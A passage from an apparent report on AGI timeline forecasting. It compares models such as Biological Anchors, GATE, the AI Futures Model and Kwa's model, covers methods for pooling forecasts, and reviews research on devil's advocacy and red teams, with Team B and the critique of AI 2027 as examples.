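A modeller can turn some structural questions into parameters. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group that published the scenario AI 2027, includes a number for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes. Thomas Kwa objects in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing this number alone could move the model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. So parameter uncertainty can be as large as structural uncertainty, but a parameter covers only the alternatives that the modeller has thought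 of.

Changing a model's structure can move its forecast by years. When the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 model, which outside critics had faulted, its median date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later. The group attributes more of that change to better modelling than to new evidence, and mainly to a less optimistic treatment of how much AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated.

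An ensemble can express structural uncertainty as a number. If an analyst gives each model a weight, then

total variance = average variance within the models + variance between the models' means

Suppose one model centres on 2030 with a standard deviation of 3 years, and another centres on 2042 with a standard deviation of 4. With equal weights, the variance within the models averages (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5. Each mean lies 6 years from the overall mean of 2036, so the variance between the models is 36. The total variance is 48.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 7 years, compared with the 3 years an analyst would report from the first model alone.

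Even the larger figure leaves out whatever both models omit. In *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures* (2026), Derbyshire, Beard and colleagues argue that modellers represent what they know at the expense of what they don't know, which is where surprises come from. They recommend combining mathematical models with other ways of exploring the future, since a second mathematical model may have the same gaps as the first.

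### What an ensemble can contain

The oldest of the current models estimate how much computation, or "compute", AGI would need. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report derived that amount from biological comparisons, such as the brain's computing power, the computation a brain performs over a lifetime, and the computation natural selection performed over the history of life. Cotra then projected when developers could afford that much, counting better algorithms as extra compute. Her median date was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes to such inputs can move the result by decades.

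Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model keeps Cotra's method for setting the compute requirement and adds a feedback loop. The model divides AI research into many tasks. As AI systems take over more of them, research speeds up, which produces better systems that take over more tasks. With Davidson's original settings, the model's date for AGI was 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that newer data on compute and algorithms move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

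The research organisation Epoch AI has two models. GATE combines Cotra's compute method with feedback like Davidson's, and also models how automation in the wider economy pays for further AI progress. It gives 2034 with its median settings. Epoch's Direct Approach replaces the biological comparisons with scaling laws, which are regularities in how AI systems improve with more compute and data. Its median was about 2033 in March 2026.

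The AI Futures Model starts from METR's time horizons. The modellers first estimate when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. To do this, they extend METR's trend, then adjust it for slower growth in inputs such as compute, for AI's help with AI research, and for the possibility that successive doublings get easier. The second stage covers the time until AI systems match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and the third covers how fast AI systems then improve themselves.

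In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in a later update.

Kwa's model is a deliberately simple alternative with 8 parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model. It has two equations:

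growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

Here S is the efficiency of AI software, L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the level of C × S at which f reaches one half, and v sets how quickly automation rises with capability. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how much harder it becomes to improve software as it gets better.

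The feedback works through 1 − f, the share of tasks left to people. When AI does half the tasks, people can put twice as much labour into each remaining one, and at 99 percent automation they can put in a hundred times as much. This speeds up research, which raises S and, with it, f. Kwa drew the parameters at random from ranges he thought plausible, and the median run passed 99 percent automation in 2032.

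The result depends mainly on β and v. Raising β to 0.9, near the top of its range, still gives a date of about 2034. Kwa argues that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That is a strong claim to base on a model that took about 15 hours to build. He also says the model probably can't be tested on past data, because AI did very little of the work in AI research before 2025.

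Surveys and forecasting sites can join the ensemble too, although they collect judgements without a common mechanism.

| Model or method | What it dates | Central estimate | What it shares with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors (Cotra) | Transformative AI | 2050, later about 2040 | Source of the compute method in Davidson's model and GATE |
| Full Takeoff Model (Davidson) | AGI | 2040, or late 2020s to early 2030s with newer data | Cotra's compute method |
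| GATE (Epoch) | AGI | 2034 | Cotra's compute method |
| Direct Approach (Epoch) | Transformative AI | About 2033 | Same organisation as GATE |
| AI Futures Model | Automated coder | Mid-2028 or mid-2030, slightly earlier since | METR's time horizons, Epoch's data |
| Kwa's model | 99 percent automation of AI research | 2032 | Structure of the AI Futures Model, compute growth in line with Epoch's |
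| 2023 survey of AI researchers | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 | Respondents may know the models |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | About 2033 | Forecasters may know the models |

### How the models depend on one another

The eight forecasts in the table are not all independent. Three of them use Cotra's method for setting the compute requirement, so all three are wrong if brain comparisons are a poor guide to what AGI needs. Cotra and Davidson also published their models through the same funder, Open Philanthropy.

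Kwa's model does not use METR's time horizons, so a flaw in that series would affect it less than it would affect the AI Futures Model. The two models are otherwise closely related. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes Kwa's model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Kwa took his parameter ranges partly from other timelines models, and his compute projections after 2030 approximate the AI Futures Model's. He was also the first author of the 2025 paper that introduced METR's time horizons. His finding that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are "fairly robust to simplifications" helps to check whether those conclusions depend on the model's complexity, but it is weak evidence about the assumptions that both models make.

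The same problem can arise inside a single model. In their later 2026 update, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate how capable an automated coder must be. One extrapolates METR's time horizons, and another extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The third, which the group weights most heavily, extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

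A simplified version of the uplift method uses three of Kokotajlo's estimates: uplift is now 2, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The group derives a shorter doubling time of about 3.5 months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which would reduce the total to 15 months.

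All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the three share the rest of the AI Futures Model, including its assumptions about compute and research, so their agreement supports one setting in the model more than the model as a whole. Their inputs also overlap, because Anthropic appears in the evidence for both uplift and revenue. Kokotajlo chose his five-month figure partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, and the group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views.

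An organiser can map this dependence by again supposing that one input is wrong and checking which dates would move. If METR's tasks were a poor guide to real work, the time-horizon version of the AI Futures Model would lose its main support, and the Metaculus forecast might move because its forecasters follow the same news. Cotra's estimate would not change. If Epoch had overestimated future growth in compute, the dates from nearly every quantitative model in the table would probably move later.

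### Does the shift to earlier dates count once or several times?

Most of the forecast dates have moved earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the survey median for machines that outperform humans at every task fell from 2060 to 2047. The Metaculus median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30 percent, up from about 15 percent.

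Sarma and colleagues treat this shift as a robust signal because it appears in "multiple independent methods". The methods do use different procedures. The shift also appears under a different definition, since the same survey's median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. But the same news can still affect forecasts made with different procedures.

The reasons for the shifts are more informative than their number. Davidson's date moved because compute and algorithms improved faster than he had assumed. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's moved mostly because of METR's series, including results for three newly tested AI models and a faster estimated doubling time. The Metaculus forecast often moves after a major model release. These shifts rest on roughly two bodies of evidence, growth in the inputs to AI and measured improvement in AI systems. Faster growth in inputs is also one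 cause of that improvement.

The evidence for the shift therefore looks more like two partly related confirmations than five or six, and it supports the direction of the change more than any particular year. The survey median was still 24 years away when researchers gave it, within the 15 to 25 years forecasters have tended to choose in the past. The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved both ways. Kokotajlo's estimate went from about 2027 to about 2030 during 2025 before returning to 2028, which at least suggests he was responding to evidence and not just following a trend among forecasters.

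### RAND's review of the field

Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasting with weather forecasting and macroeconomics, where competing groups have refined one another's models for decades. AGI forecasting has few independent modellers. Biological Anchors received thoughtful criticism, but nobody has systematically replicated it or the other influential models.

Three of the review's eight recommendations concern the use of forecasts. Officials should treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider a plan, and ask how each forecast would change under different policies. The other five would improve the forecasts themselves through diverse methods, independent validation, continuous testing of AI systems, faster monitoring, and better records inside AI companies of how much AI research AI systems are doing.

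Sarma and colleagues want funders to bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers on complex systems. They also want new models with different structural assumptions, to find out whether the existing ones agree because they are right or because they share blind spots. This concern is in tension with the review's description of the present methods as independent. If nobody has yet ruled out shared blind spots, agreement among those methods deserves less weight than agreement among independent methods would.

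To validate the models, they propose that outside researchers replicate Biological Anchors and similar models, find out which parameters matter most, and construct scenarios in which the predictions fail. They also propose a common record of the assumptions in each leading model. This record would probably take the least effort and would be useful immediately, because an organiser can't judge how much two models depend on each other without knowing what went into them. Several institutions should do this work, and they should be independent of the companies whose progress they forecast.

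The review discloses that three language models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did most of the drafting. They drew on knowledge from their training, so the review has its own problem of dependence. The human researchers supplied outlines and direction, and they found wrong dates, misattributed quotations, overstated confidence and references to nonexistent papers in the drafts. Each coauthor later checked every reference in the manuscript.

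Sarma and colleagues saw no systematic bias from these errors but say they stayed alert to blind spots shared by the language models. Checking references can remove a false citation, but it is much less likely to reveal a line of criticism that all three language models left out. The review's acknowledgements are somewhat reassuring because they include people with opposing views, among them Cotra, Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy. But the review also covers models by Cotra and Kokotajlo.

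### Ways to combine the forecasts

The simplest option is to display the forecasts side by side, each with its target, date and main assumptions. This keeps each forecast intact but leaves readers to decide how much weight to give it. An organiser who wants a single probability has to choose a rule for combining the forecasts.

A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + ... + wₙpₙ

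where the weights add up to 1. The AI Futures Project uses a weighted mixture of this kind to combine its three methods for dating the automated coder.

The other common rule averages odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 80 percent is odds of 4 and 20 percent is odds of 1/4. For n forecasts with equal weights,

O = (o₁ × o₂ × ... × oₙ)^(1/n), and p = O / (1 + O)

Suppose three models assign probabilities of 10, 20 and 80 percent to an event. Their plain average is 36.7 percent. Their odds are 1/9, 1/4 and 4, which multiply to 1/9. The cube root of that product, 0.481, is the geometric mean of the odds, and converting it back to a probability gives 0.481/1.481, or 32.5 percent.

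The two results are close here, but an extreme forecast can move the geometric mean of odds much more than the plain average. If the lowest forecast falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the plain average drops only to 33.4 percent, while the geometric mean of odds drops to 9.1 percent. A single forecast of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the others were. This makes it a poor choice when one model may be badly overconfident. Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records, reduces the problem by trimming the extremes before averaging the odds. In January 2023, its members' combined forecast gave about a 28 percent chance of AGI or transformative AI by 2030, with a median of about 2043.

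An advantage of the odds rule is that it gives the same result whether the organiser combines the forecasts before or after the forecasters update on new evidence. Suppose everyone in the example learns something that doubles the odds of the event. The odds rule gives 49.0 percent in either order. The linear pool gives 53.7 percent if the organiser combines the forecasts first and 46.8 percent if the forecasters update first.

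The linear pool is easier to use when a forecast covers several periods. Suppose one model gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2030, 10 percent in the 2030s and 10 percent later or never. A second model gives 10, 10 and 80 percent. Taking the geometric mean of the odds for each period gives 40, 10 and 40 percent, which add up to only 90, so the organiser has to rescale them. The linear pool gives 45, 10 and 45 percent, which add up to 100.

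The median of that pooled forecast is still misleading, because it falls in the 2030s, the decade to which both models assign a low probability. A planner would learn much more from the full distribution, with its two separate peaks, than from a published forecast of "AGI in the mid-2030s".

### Weights for skill and independence

Equal weights are hard to defend if some models are better than others, but nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI from which to calculate better weights. Forecasters do have track records on shorter-term questions. In Jacob Steinhardt's experiment from 2021 to 2023, machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. By the second year, the researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Sarma and colleagues regard turning such results into weights for long-range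 forecasts as an open problem.

Weighting models by their independence takes less information, because an organiser can often see which models share data or assumptions. Suppose three models are equally accurate, the errors of the first two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third model's errors are independent of both. The weights that minimise the variance of the combined error are about 26 percent for each of the first two and 49 percent for the third, so the two related models together get only slightly more weight than the third.

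The correlations between real models are unknown, but the organiser can approximate the same result by averaging first within each family and then across families. If the models at 10 and 20 percent in the earlier example both rely on METR's time horizons, they average 15 percent. Averaging that with the independent 80 percent gives 47.5 percent instead of 36.7 percent. In this example, how the models are grouped affects the result more than whether the organiser averages probabilities or odds.

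This method also gives a lone, unusual model as much weight as a whole family of models. An organiser should therefore first require such a model to meet some minimum standard, such as a plausible mechanism and a reasonable fit to past data.

### Lessons from epidemics and climate

Epidemiologists and climate scientists have more experience with ensembles. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected short-range forecasts from many research teams and combined them. Within weeks the organisers could compare forecast deaths with recorded deaths to see which models did well and whether the ensemble did better. Forecasters of AI progress can check forecasts of benchmark results this way, but not forecasts of AGI.

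Climate modellers run the same experiments on different models and compare the results. Some of these models share code, so counting them overstates the independent evidence. Cotra's model, Davidson's model and GATE are similarly related, though they share a method rather than code.

After climate scientists narrowed the estimated range of global warming, critics worried that its upper end would look like a firm limit. Derbyshire and colleagues repeat this concern and add that the narrower range might discourage people from acting. The range of an ensemble of AI forecasts could be misread in the same way. If most models of AI progress give central dates between 2028 and 2034, that range shows how far apart the modellers' best guesses are, but not that AGI will arrive by 2034, or even that the modellers think it will. For example, in December 2025 Lifland's median for the automated coder was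 mid-2032, but he gave a 10 percent chance that it would come after 2085.

Both precedents have advantages that AI forecasting lacks. Epidemic forecasters soon learn how accurate their forecasts were, and climate modellers can build on settled physics, such as the conservation of energy. No comparable law connects compute to general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasting is more like climate projection in its early years, or preparing for a pandemic that has not yet begun, where the stakes are high and the events are too rare to provide regular feedback.

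Forecasts can prevent an outcome as well as bring it about, which makes them even harder to score. Derbyshire and colleagues point out that scenarios of rapid coronavirus spread helped justify quarantines, which then prevented that spread. Scoring such a scenario as a failed prediction would be unfair.

The AI Futures Project now avoids this difficulty by forecasting what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. But if governments or companies slow development down, nobody will know for certain whether the forecast was right. The group still checks its older work against events and estimates that AI progress has run at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the speed in AI 2027, depending on which measures it uses and how it combines them.

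### When to leave forecasts uncombined

An organiser should not combine forecasts of different events, because the average date would not be a forecast of any of them. An automated coder, 99 percent automation of AI research, and machines that outperform humans at every task are different targets, and the first could arrive years before the last. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Averaging the two would give about 2081, which is more than 30 years from either median.

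Forecasts can also assume different conditions. The AI Futures Project's current dates assume that nobody slows AI down, while a survey respondent or a Metaculus forecaster may have allowed for regulation, war or a fall in investment. The organiser could ask everyone for a forecast under the same condition, plus a separate probability that the condition will hold. Without those answers, a combined number would mix disagreement about technology with disagreement about politics.

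Sometimes the organiser can still use one forecast to check another. If full automation of AI research requires automated coding, it can't be more likely than automated coding to happen by 2030. A forecaster who gives automated coding 30 percent and full automation of AI research 40 percent has made a mistake or is using a different definition. The organiser can ask which, and how long the gap between the two events is likely to be. With an estimate of that gap, forecasters could convert a forecast of one event into a forecast of the other, and it would then make sense to combine their forecasts.

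## Devil's advocates and red teams

Averaging a flawed model with several sound ones dilutes its mistakes but doesn't reveal them, so somebody has to examine the model and argue against it.

### Who criticises, and who has to answer

A devil's advocate is a group member told to argue against the favoured view, whatever their own view. The Catholic Church created the role in 1587 to make the case against candidates for sainthood. According to the psychologist Charlan Nemeth in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), the Church dropped the traditional position in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. It heard him and decided his argument was irrelevant.

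Hitchens was an authentic dissenter, someone who holds the opposing view and would argue for it without being asked.

In dialectical inquiry, two groups argue from opposite assumptions. One might plan for AGI in 2030 and the other for no AGI before 2060. They then debate and try to agree on which assumptions to keep. According to Cosier, the main difference from devil's advocacy is that dialectical inquiry requires an alternative course of action, whereas a devil's advocate only has to find fault.

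A red team is a group of people assigned to find what is wrong with a forecast, model or plan. They normally come from outside the group that produced it.

| Form of criticism | Who chooses the target | Does the critic believe the criticism? | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | The group, by favouring a view | Not necessarily | The rest of the group |
| Dialectical inquiry | The organiser, by setting the opposing assumptions | Not necessarily | Each side answers the other |
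| Red team | Usually the sponsor | Not necessarily | The forecasters, if the sponsor insists |
| Authentic dissent | The dissenter | Yes | Nobody, unless the rules require it |

The forms overlap, since a sponsor can fill a red team with authentic dissenters.

### Assigned critics compared with consensus

Most experiments on assigned criticism come from research on business strategy. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared groups of fast-rising middle managers who made strategic decisions using one of these three approaches. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to significantly better decisions than consensus, with no difference between the two. Managers in those groups also reported rethinking their own assumptions more than managers in the consensus groups did, but they were less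 willing to accept their group's decision.

This agreed with earlier work. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, lists a 1986 study by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan among those showing that both techniques can improve decisions. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of research on devil's advocacy found that individuals who faced a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not.

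Researchers have not settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. Among the 52 studies since 1969 that Fjermestad counts, the experiments, mostly on students, favour devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies, mostly on practising managers, support dialectical inquiry. One possible reason is that managers know their business well enough to write a serious alternative plan, which is hard for students who have just read a short case. Fjermestad also points out that leaders took part in the field studies but not in the experiments. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, reports an experiment with 25 groups in which those using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

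We can infer little about forecasting accuracy from these results. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), for example, measured the quality of recommendations and assumptions. Groups using either technique did better than the average of their own members, but a group could do that by copying its best member. Because these were laboratory exercises, no later event could show whether a recommendation would have worked.

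Some experiments came closer to forecasting by using multiple-cue probability learning tasks, in which people learn to predict an outcome from several imperfect clues and researchers score their predictions. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, describe the findings from such tasks as equivocal and suggest that biases in the tasks may have affected them. The evidence for assigned critics is therefore weakest on predictive accuracy, the measure that matters most to forecasters.

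### Role-played and authentic dissent

Nemeth and her students at Berkeley began testing in 1998 whether a role-played critic works as well as a real one. Each participant sat behind a partition and used a computer to discuss a personal injury case with three others and agree on compensation. The experimenters had written the others' messages in advance. All the participants favoured less than $150,000, and two of the others agreed with them. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, argued for a much higher sum and presented this as a sincere opinion, or made the same argument after the experimenter had told that person to play devil's advocate.

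The participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in support of the view they already held, so an exercise meant to make them question that view seems to have helped them defend it.

In a second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*) tested whether the advocate's real opinion made a difference. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. In every group with a dissenter, one member worked for the experimenters and typed the same scripted objections. In one condition she was an authentic dissenter. In three others she played devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know her real view, knew she disagreed with her script, or knew she agreed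 with it.

Authentic dissent led participants to produce more solutions afterwards, and more creative ones. None of the three versions of devil's advocacy made a significant difference. This was true even when the advocate believed the position she argued and the group knew it, because the experimenter had still asked her to play the role. Nemeth's explanation is that people don't engage with a role-player in the same way, since they can't persuade her to change her position.

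These findings are compatible with those of Schweiger and colleagues, whose devil's advocacy groups did better than groups that were trying to agree, because Nemeth's did worse than a different comparison group, one with a real opponent. The procedures also differed. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) raise the possibility that making a group write down and defend its assumptions may help by imposing some order on the discussion, even if nobody finds the critic convincing. They also question whether creative solutions are necessarily better, and whether the effects of dissent on individuals carry over to group decisions.

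### Groups with a right answer to find

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied real disagreement using a problem with a known best answer. Groups of three students chose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student received only part of this information, which showed three good and three bad points for the best candidate and four good and two bad for each rival. The group could identify the best candidate only by pooling its members' information.

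The students stated their preferences before the discussion, and the experimenters used these to form the groups.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

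Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71 percent of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for the others. One group that agreed from the start discussed no information; its members announced their preferences and chose the candidate they all liked. Whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed made no difference to the success rate.

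The improvement from 7 to 26 percent is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and most groups in which every member started out wrong still failed. A 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus, who devised this kind of task, found the opposite effect. In that experiment, 12 percent of groups given conflicting information succeeded, compared with 24 percent of groups given information that favoured one wrong answer. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues consider their test sounder because they formed groups from people who actually disagreed.

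They also told every group that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member knew something the others didn't. A panel forecasting AGI has no such assurance, and its members could share everything they know and still lack a fact the forecast depends on.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. A member who really preferred another option reduced this tendency more than an appointed devil's advocate did.

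An organiser should therefore look for a real opponent before assigning someone to act as one. If everybody agrees, a written counter-case may be the next best option. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that after staff at the investment firm Finchwood Capital decide to buy a stock, they spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, then answer questions about what they wrote. A forecaster with a median of 2030 could likewise write the case for 2045 and answer questions about it before publishing.

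### Team B

In 1976 the CIA, then led by George H. W. Bush, let outside experts challenge its annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces, after a presidential advisory board pressed for it. Two panels examined Soviet air defence and missile accuracy. A third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B".

The panel saw the CIA's classified evidence and concluded that the agency had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions. It mainly argued that American analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The official estimate that followed was more pessimistic than earlier ones, though how much Team B contributed to the change is still disputed.

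Some of the panel's own estimates were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice as many as were in service. It also found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that one might be operating unseen. On that reasoning, finding a system and failing to find one would both count as signs of a threat.

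Team B's defenders reply that its real subject was Soviet intentions, which a count of bombers doesn't settle. They can also point out that the CIA had underestimated Soviet missile deployments in the 1960s, which was good reason to question its methods.

Team B had much of what the experiments support, including critics who believed what they said and an agency that had to listen. The problem was that the organisers deliberately chose people known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat than the official consensus, and no third team argued that the CIA's estimates were already too high. A Senate committee later objected that the panel represented only one segment of opinion.

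A red team can make a forecast worse, even when all its criticisms are valid, if its members all expect the forecast to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose a model contains six mistakes. Three each make its AGI date a year too early and three each make it a year too late, so they cancel and the date happens to be right. A red team of people who think AGI is far away looks only for reasons why the date is too early. It finds the first three mistakes, the modellers correct them, and the date is now three years too late. A sponsor can reduce this risk by recruiting critics who expect the forecast to be wrong in opposite directions.

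### The dispute over AI 2027

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. The authors supported the scenario with several forecasts, including a computer model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to outperform the best human programmers. They presented 2027 as a plausible year for these events.

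In June 2025, the pseudonymous critic titotal criticized the AI 2027 timeline model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The critic, self-described as a computational physicist with some knowledge of AI but no claim to expertise, worked on it in spare time. The model had only about 300 lines of code, so one person could go through all of it.

A main target was the model's treatment of time horizons. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, its growth is exponential. The AI 2027 model gave substantial weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

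T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, the total approaches 10T but never exceeds it. If the first doubling takes six months, the time horizon would become infinite after 60 months.

| Doublings needed | Months if each takes 6 months | Months if each is 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 39 |
| 20 | 120 | 53 |
| 30 | 180 | 57 |

Suppose the target is ten doublings away. If today's AI systems had a horizon a million times shorter, they would need about 20 doublings beyond those ten. At a constant pace, the extra doublings would add ten years to the forecast, but on the superexponential curve they add only a year and a half. The choice of curve largely determines the date, and the measured abilities of present systems affect it much less than a reader would expect.

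The modellers had a reason to expect some acceleration. Someone who can manage a two-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a four-year one, whereas going from two-hour tasks to four-hour tasks may take more. But this is no reason to choose a 10 percent reduction over 3 percent, or to assume that the reduction should continue at the same rate indefinitely.

The critique also faulted the published graphs and the model's "exponential" alternative, which titotal argued was not truly exponential. Some of these problems were hard to find even with the code available. *The practical value of flawed models* recounts that another reader had experimented with the simulation and set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. That reader still missed how strangely the curve behaved and several of the other problems titotal described. AI 2027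 had also circulated widely in draft, and these features remained in the published version.

### The reply and the changes

The AI 2027 team cooperated with titotal. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, checked the article for errors before it appeared. He released an updated model on 8 June, after titotal had written most of the critique. According to titotal, the update addressed some objections, but most still stood.

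Lifland conceded that the model was imperfect but thought it was better than the other timelines models available. He also argued that publishing it had opened the forecast's reasoning to this kind of criticism and given others something to build on.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces many of the disagreements to how closely a model's calculations and graphs should match past data, and finds titotal's standard too strict in several places. It also objects to the word "bad" in the critique's title. The argument about tone continued in the comments, where a contributor to AI 2027 said the team had presented its work carefully.

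The more substantial disagreement was over what to do without a good model. titotal argued that a model needs a strong conceptual justification or a record of fitting the data before anyone relies on it, and people were making life decisions based on this one. Critics replied that people have to plan anyway, and asked which better model they should use. The critique was closer to devil's advocacy than to dialectical inquiry in this respect, because titotal could point out faults without having to offer a rival forecast. This is a legitimate role, since readers can learn that a calculation doesn't support a date without learning the right date.

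For the same reason, the flaws in the model don't show that its dates were wrong. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that progress has been only somewhat slower than in the scenario.

The group attributes the later dates in its replacement model mainly to its new treatment of AI's help with research, so titotal does not deserve all the credit for them. The model still includes the disputed acceleration as an adjustable number, which Thomas Kwa singled out because the forecast depends on it so heavily. The modellers have made the assumption easier to see and vary, but nobody has yet found the evidence to settle it.

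### What an appointed red team would need

Titotal could review the model because the modellers had published their code. An appointed red team would need at least the version of the code that produced each published graph, the input data and a record of any settings the modellers adjusted by hand. With only a written description, Titotal would have found it much harder to discover how little the starting horizon mattered.

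The red team also needs freedom to publish. Nobody could stop titotal from releasing the critique or choosing its title, though Lifland informally corrected factual errors before publication. A red team inside a company or ministry may have to submit its findings to the people who commissioned the forecast, who can delay or soften them. The red team's contract could instead give the forecasters a fixed period, such as thirty days, to correct factual errors before publication.

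The AI 2027 team also replied voluntarily. Another team could have ignored a pseudonymous critic. A sponsor should therefore require forecasters to answer each finding in writing by accepting it, rejecting it with reasons, or saying what evidence would settle it. The forecasters should also rerun the model after each accepted change so that readers can see how much it matters. Correcting one mistake might move the median from 2030 to 2033, while correcting another might move it by a month.

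Uninvited reviewers have the advantage of choosing their own targets, and nobody picks them to reach a particular conclusion. But they tend to review work that is already widely read. AI 2027's fame made weeks of unpaid work on it seem worthwhile, while an obscure model that a government department relies on may never attract such a reviewer. This is the best reason to appoint red teams. Sarma and colleagues want red teams to test the core assumptions of influential AI models.

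### Ritual, shared premises and bought criticism

A common complaint is that assigned criticism becomes a ritual in which the critic raises the expected objections, the group thanks the critic, and the plan goes ahead unchanged. Nemeth's results suggest that the group may even come away more confident than before. However, the managers studied by Schweiger and colleagues made better decisions, re-examined their views more and worked faster as they gained experience with the techniques. This is some evidence that decline isn't inevitable, although a laboratory study can't reproduce years of routine meetings. An organiser can watch for ritual by recording what each review changed. If ten reviews in a row change no numbers or assumptions, either the forecasts are excellent or the reviews are ineffective, and the organiser could find out which by planting a known error in the next model and seeing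 whether the reviewers catch it.

A red team may also share its sponsor's premises. Reviewers who all expect AGI to arrive as a single event will check the date without asking whether there is one date to forecast. The experiment with the airline pilots suggests how much this might weaken a review. Groups whose members disagreed but were all wrong found the best candidate 26 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent when one member was right from the start. Critics who share the sponsor's premises are better than no critics, but they are a poor substitute for someone who doesn't share them. The sponsor can invite people who have publicly rejected the forecast's premises and let the red team choose some of its own targets.

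Money can also bias a reviewer. One who hopes for another contract has a reason to be gentle, and one paid by a rival has a reason to be harsh. Unpaid critics have motives too, since a severe review of a famous forecast can build a reputation. The usual safeguards are to disclose who paid, and to agree on the fee and the right to publish before the work begins. These help, but they can't prove that a reviewer was impartial. Open code gives better protection because anyone can repeat a test, such as checking whether a model's forecast date barely moves when its starting point is made a million times worse, and the result doesn't depend on who paid for it.

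## Role-play games and sets of scenarios

A red team looks for mistakes in an existing forecast. In a role-play game, people with opposed aims create a story together by responding to what the others do. They may find moves and reactions that an analyst writing alone would miss, but they start from a situation that the designers chose.

### How a game about AI runs

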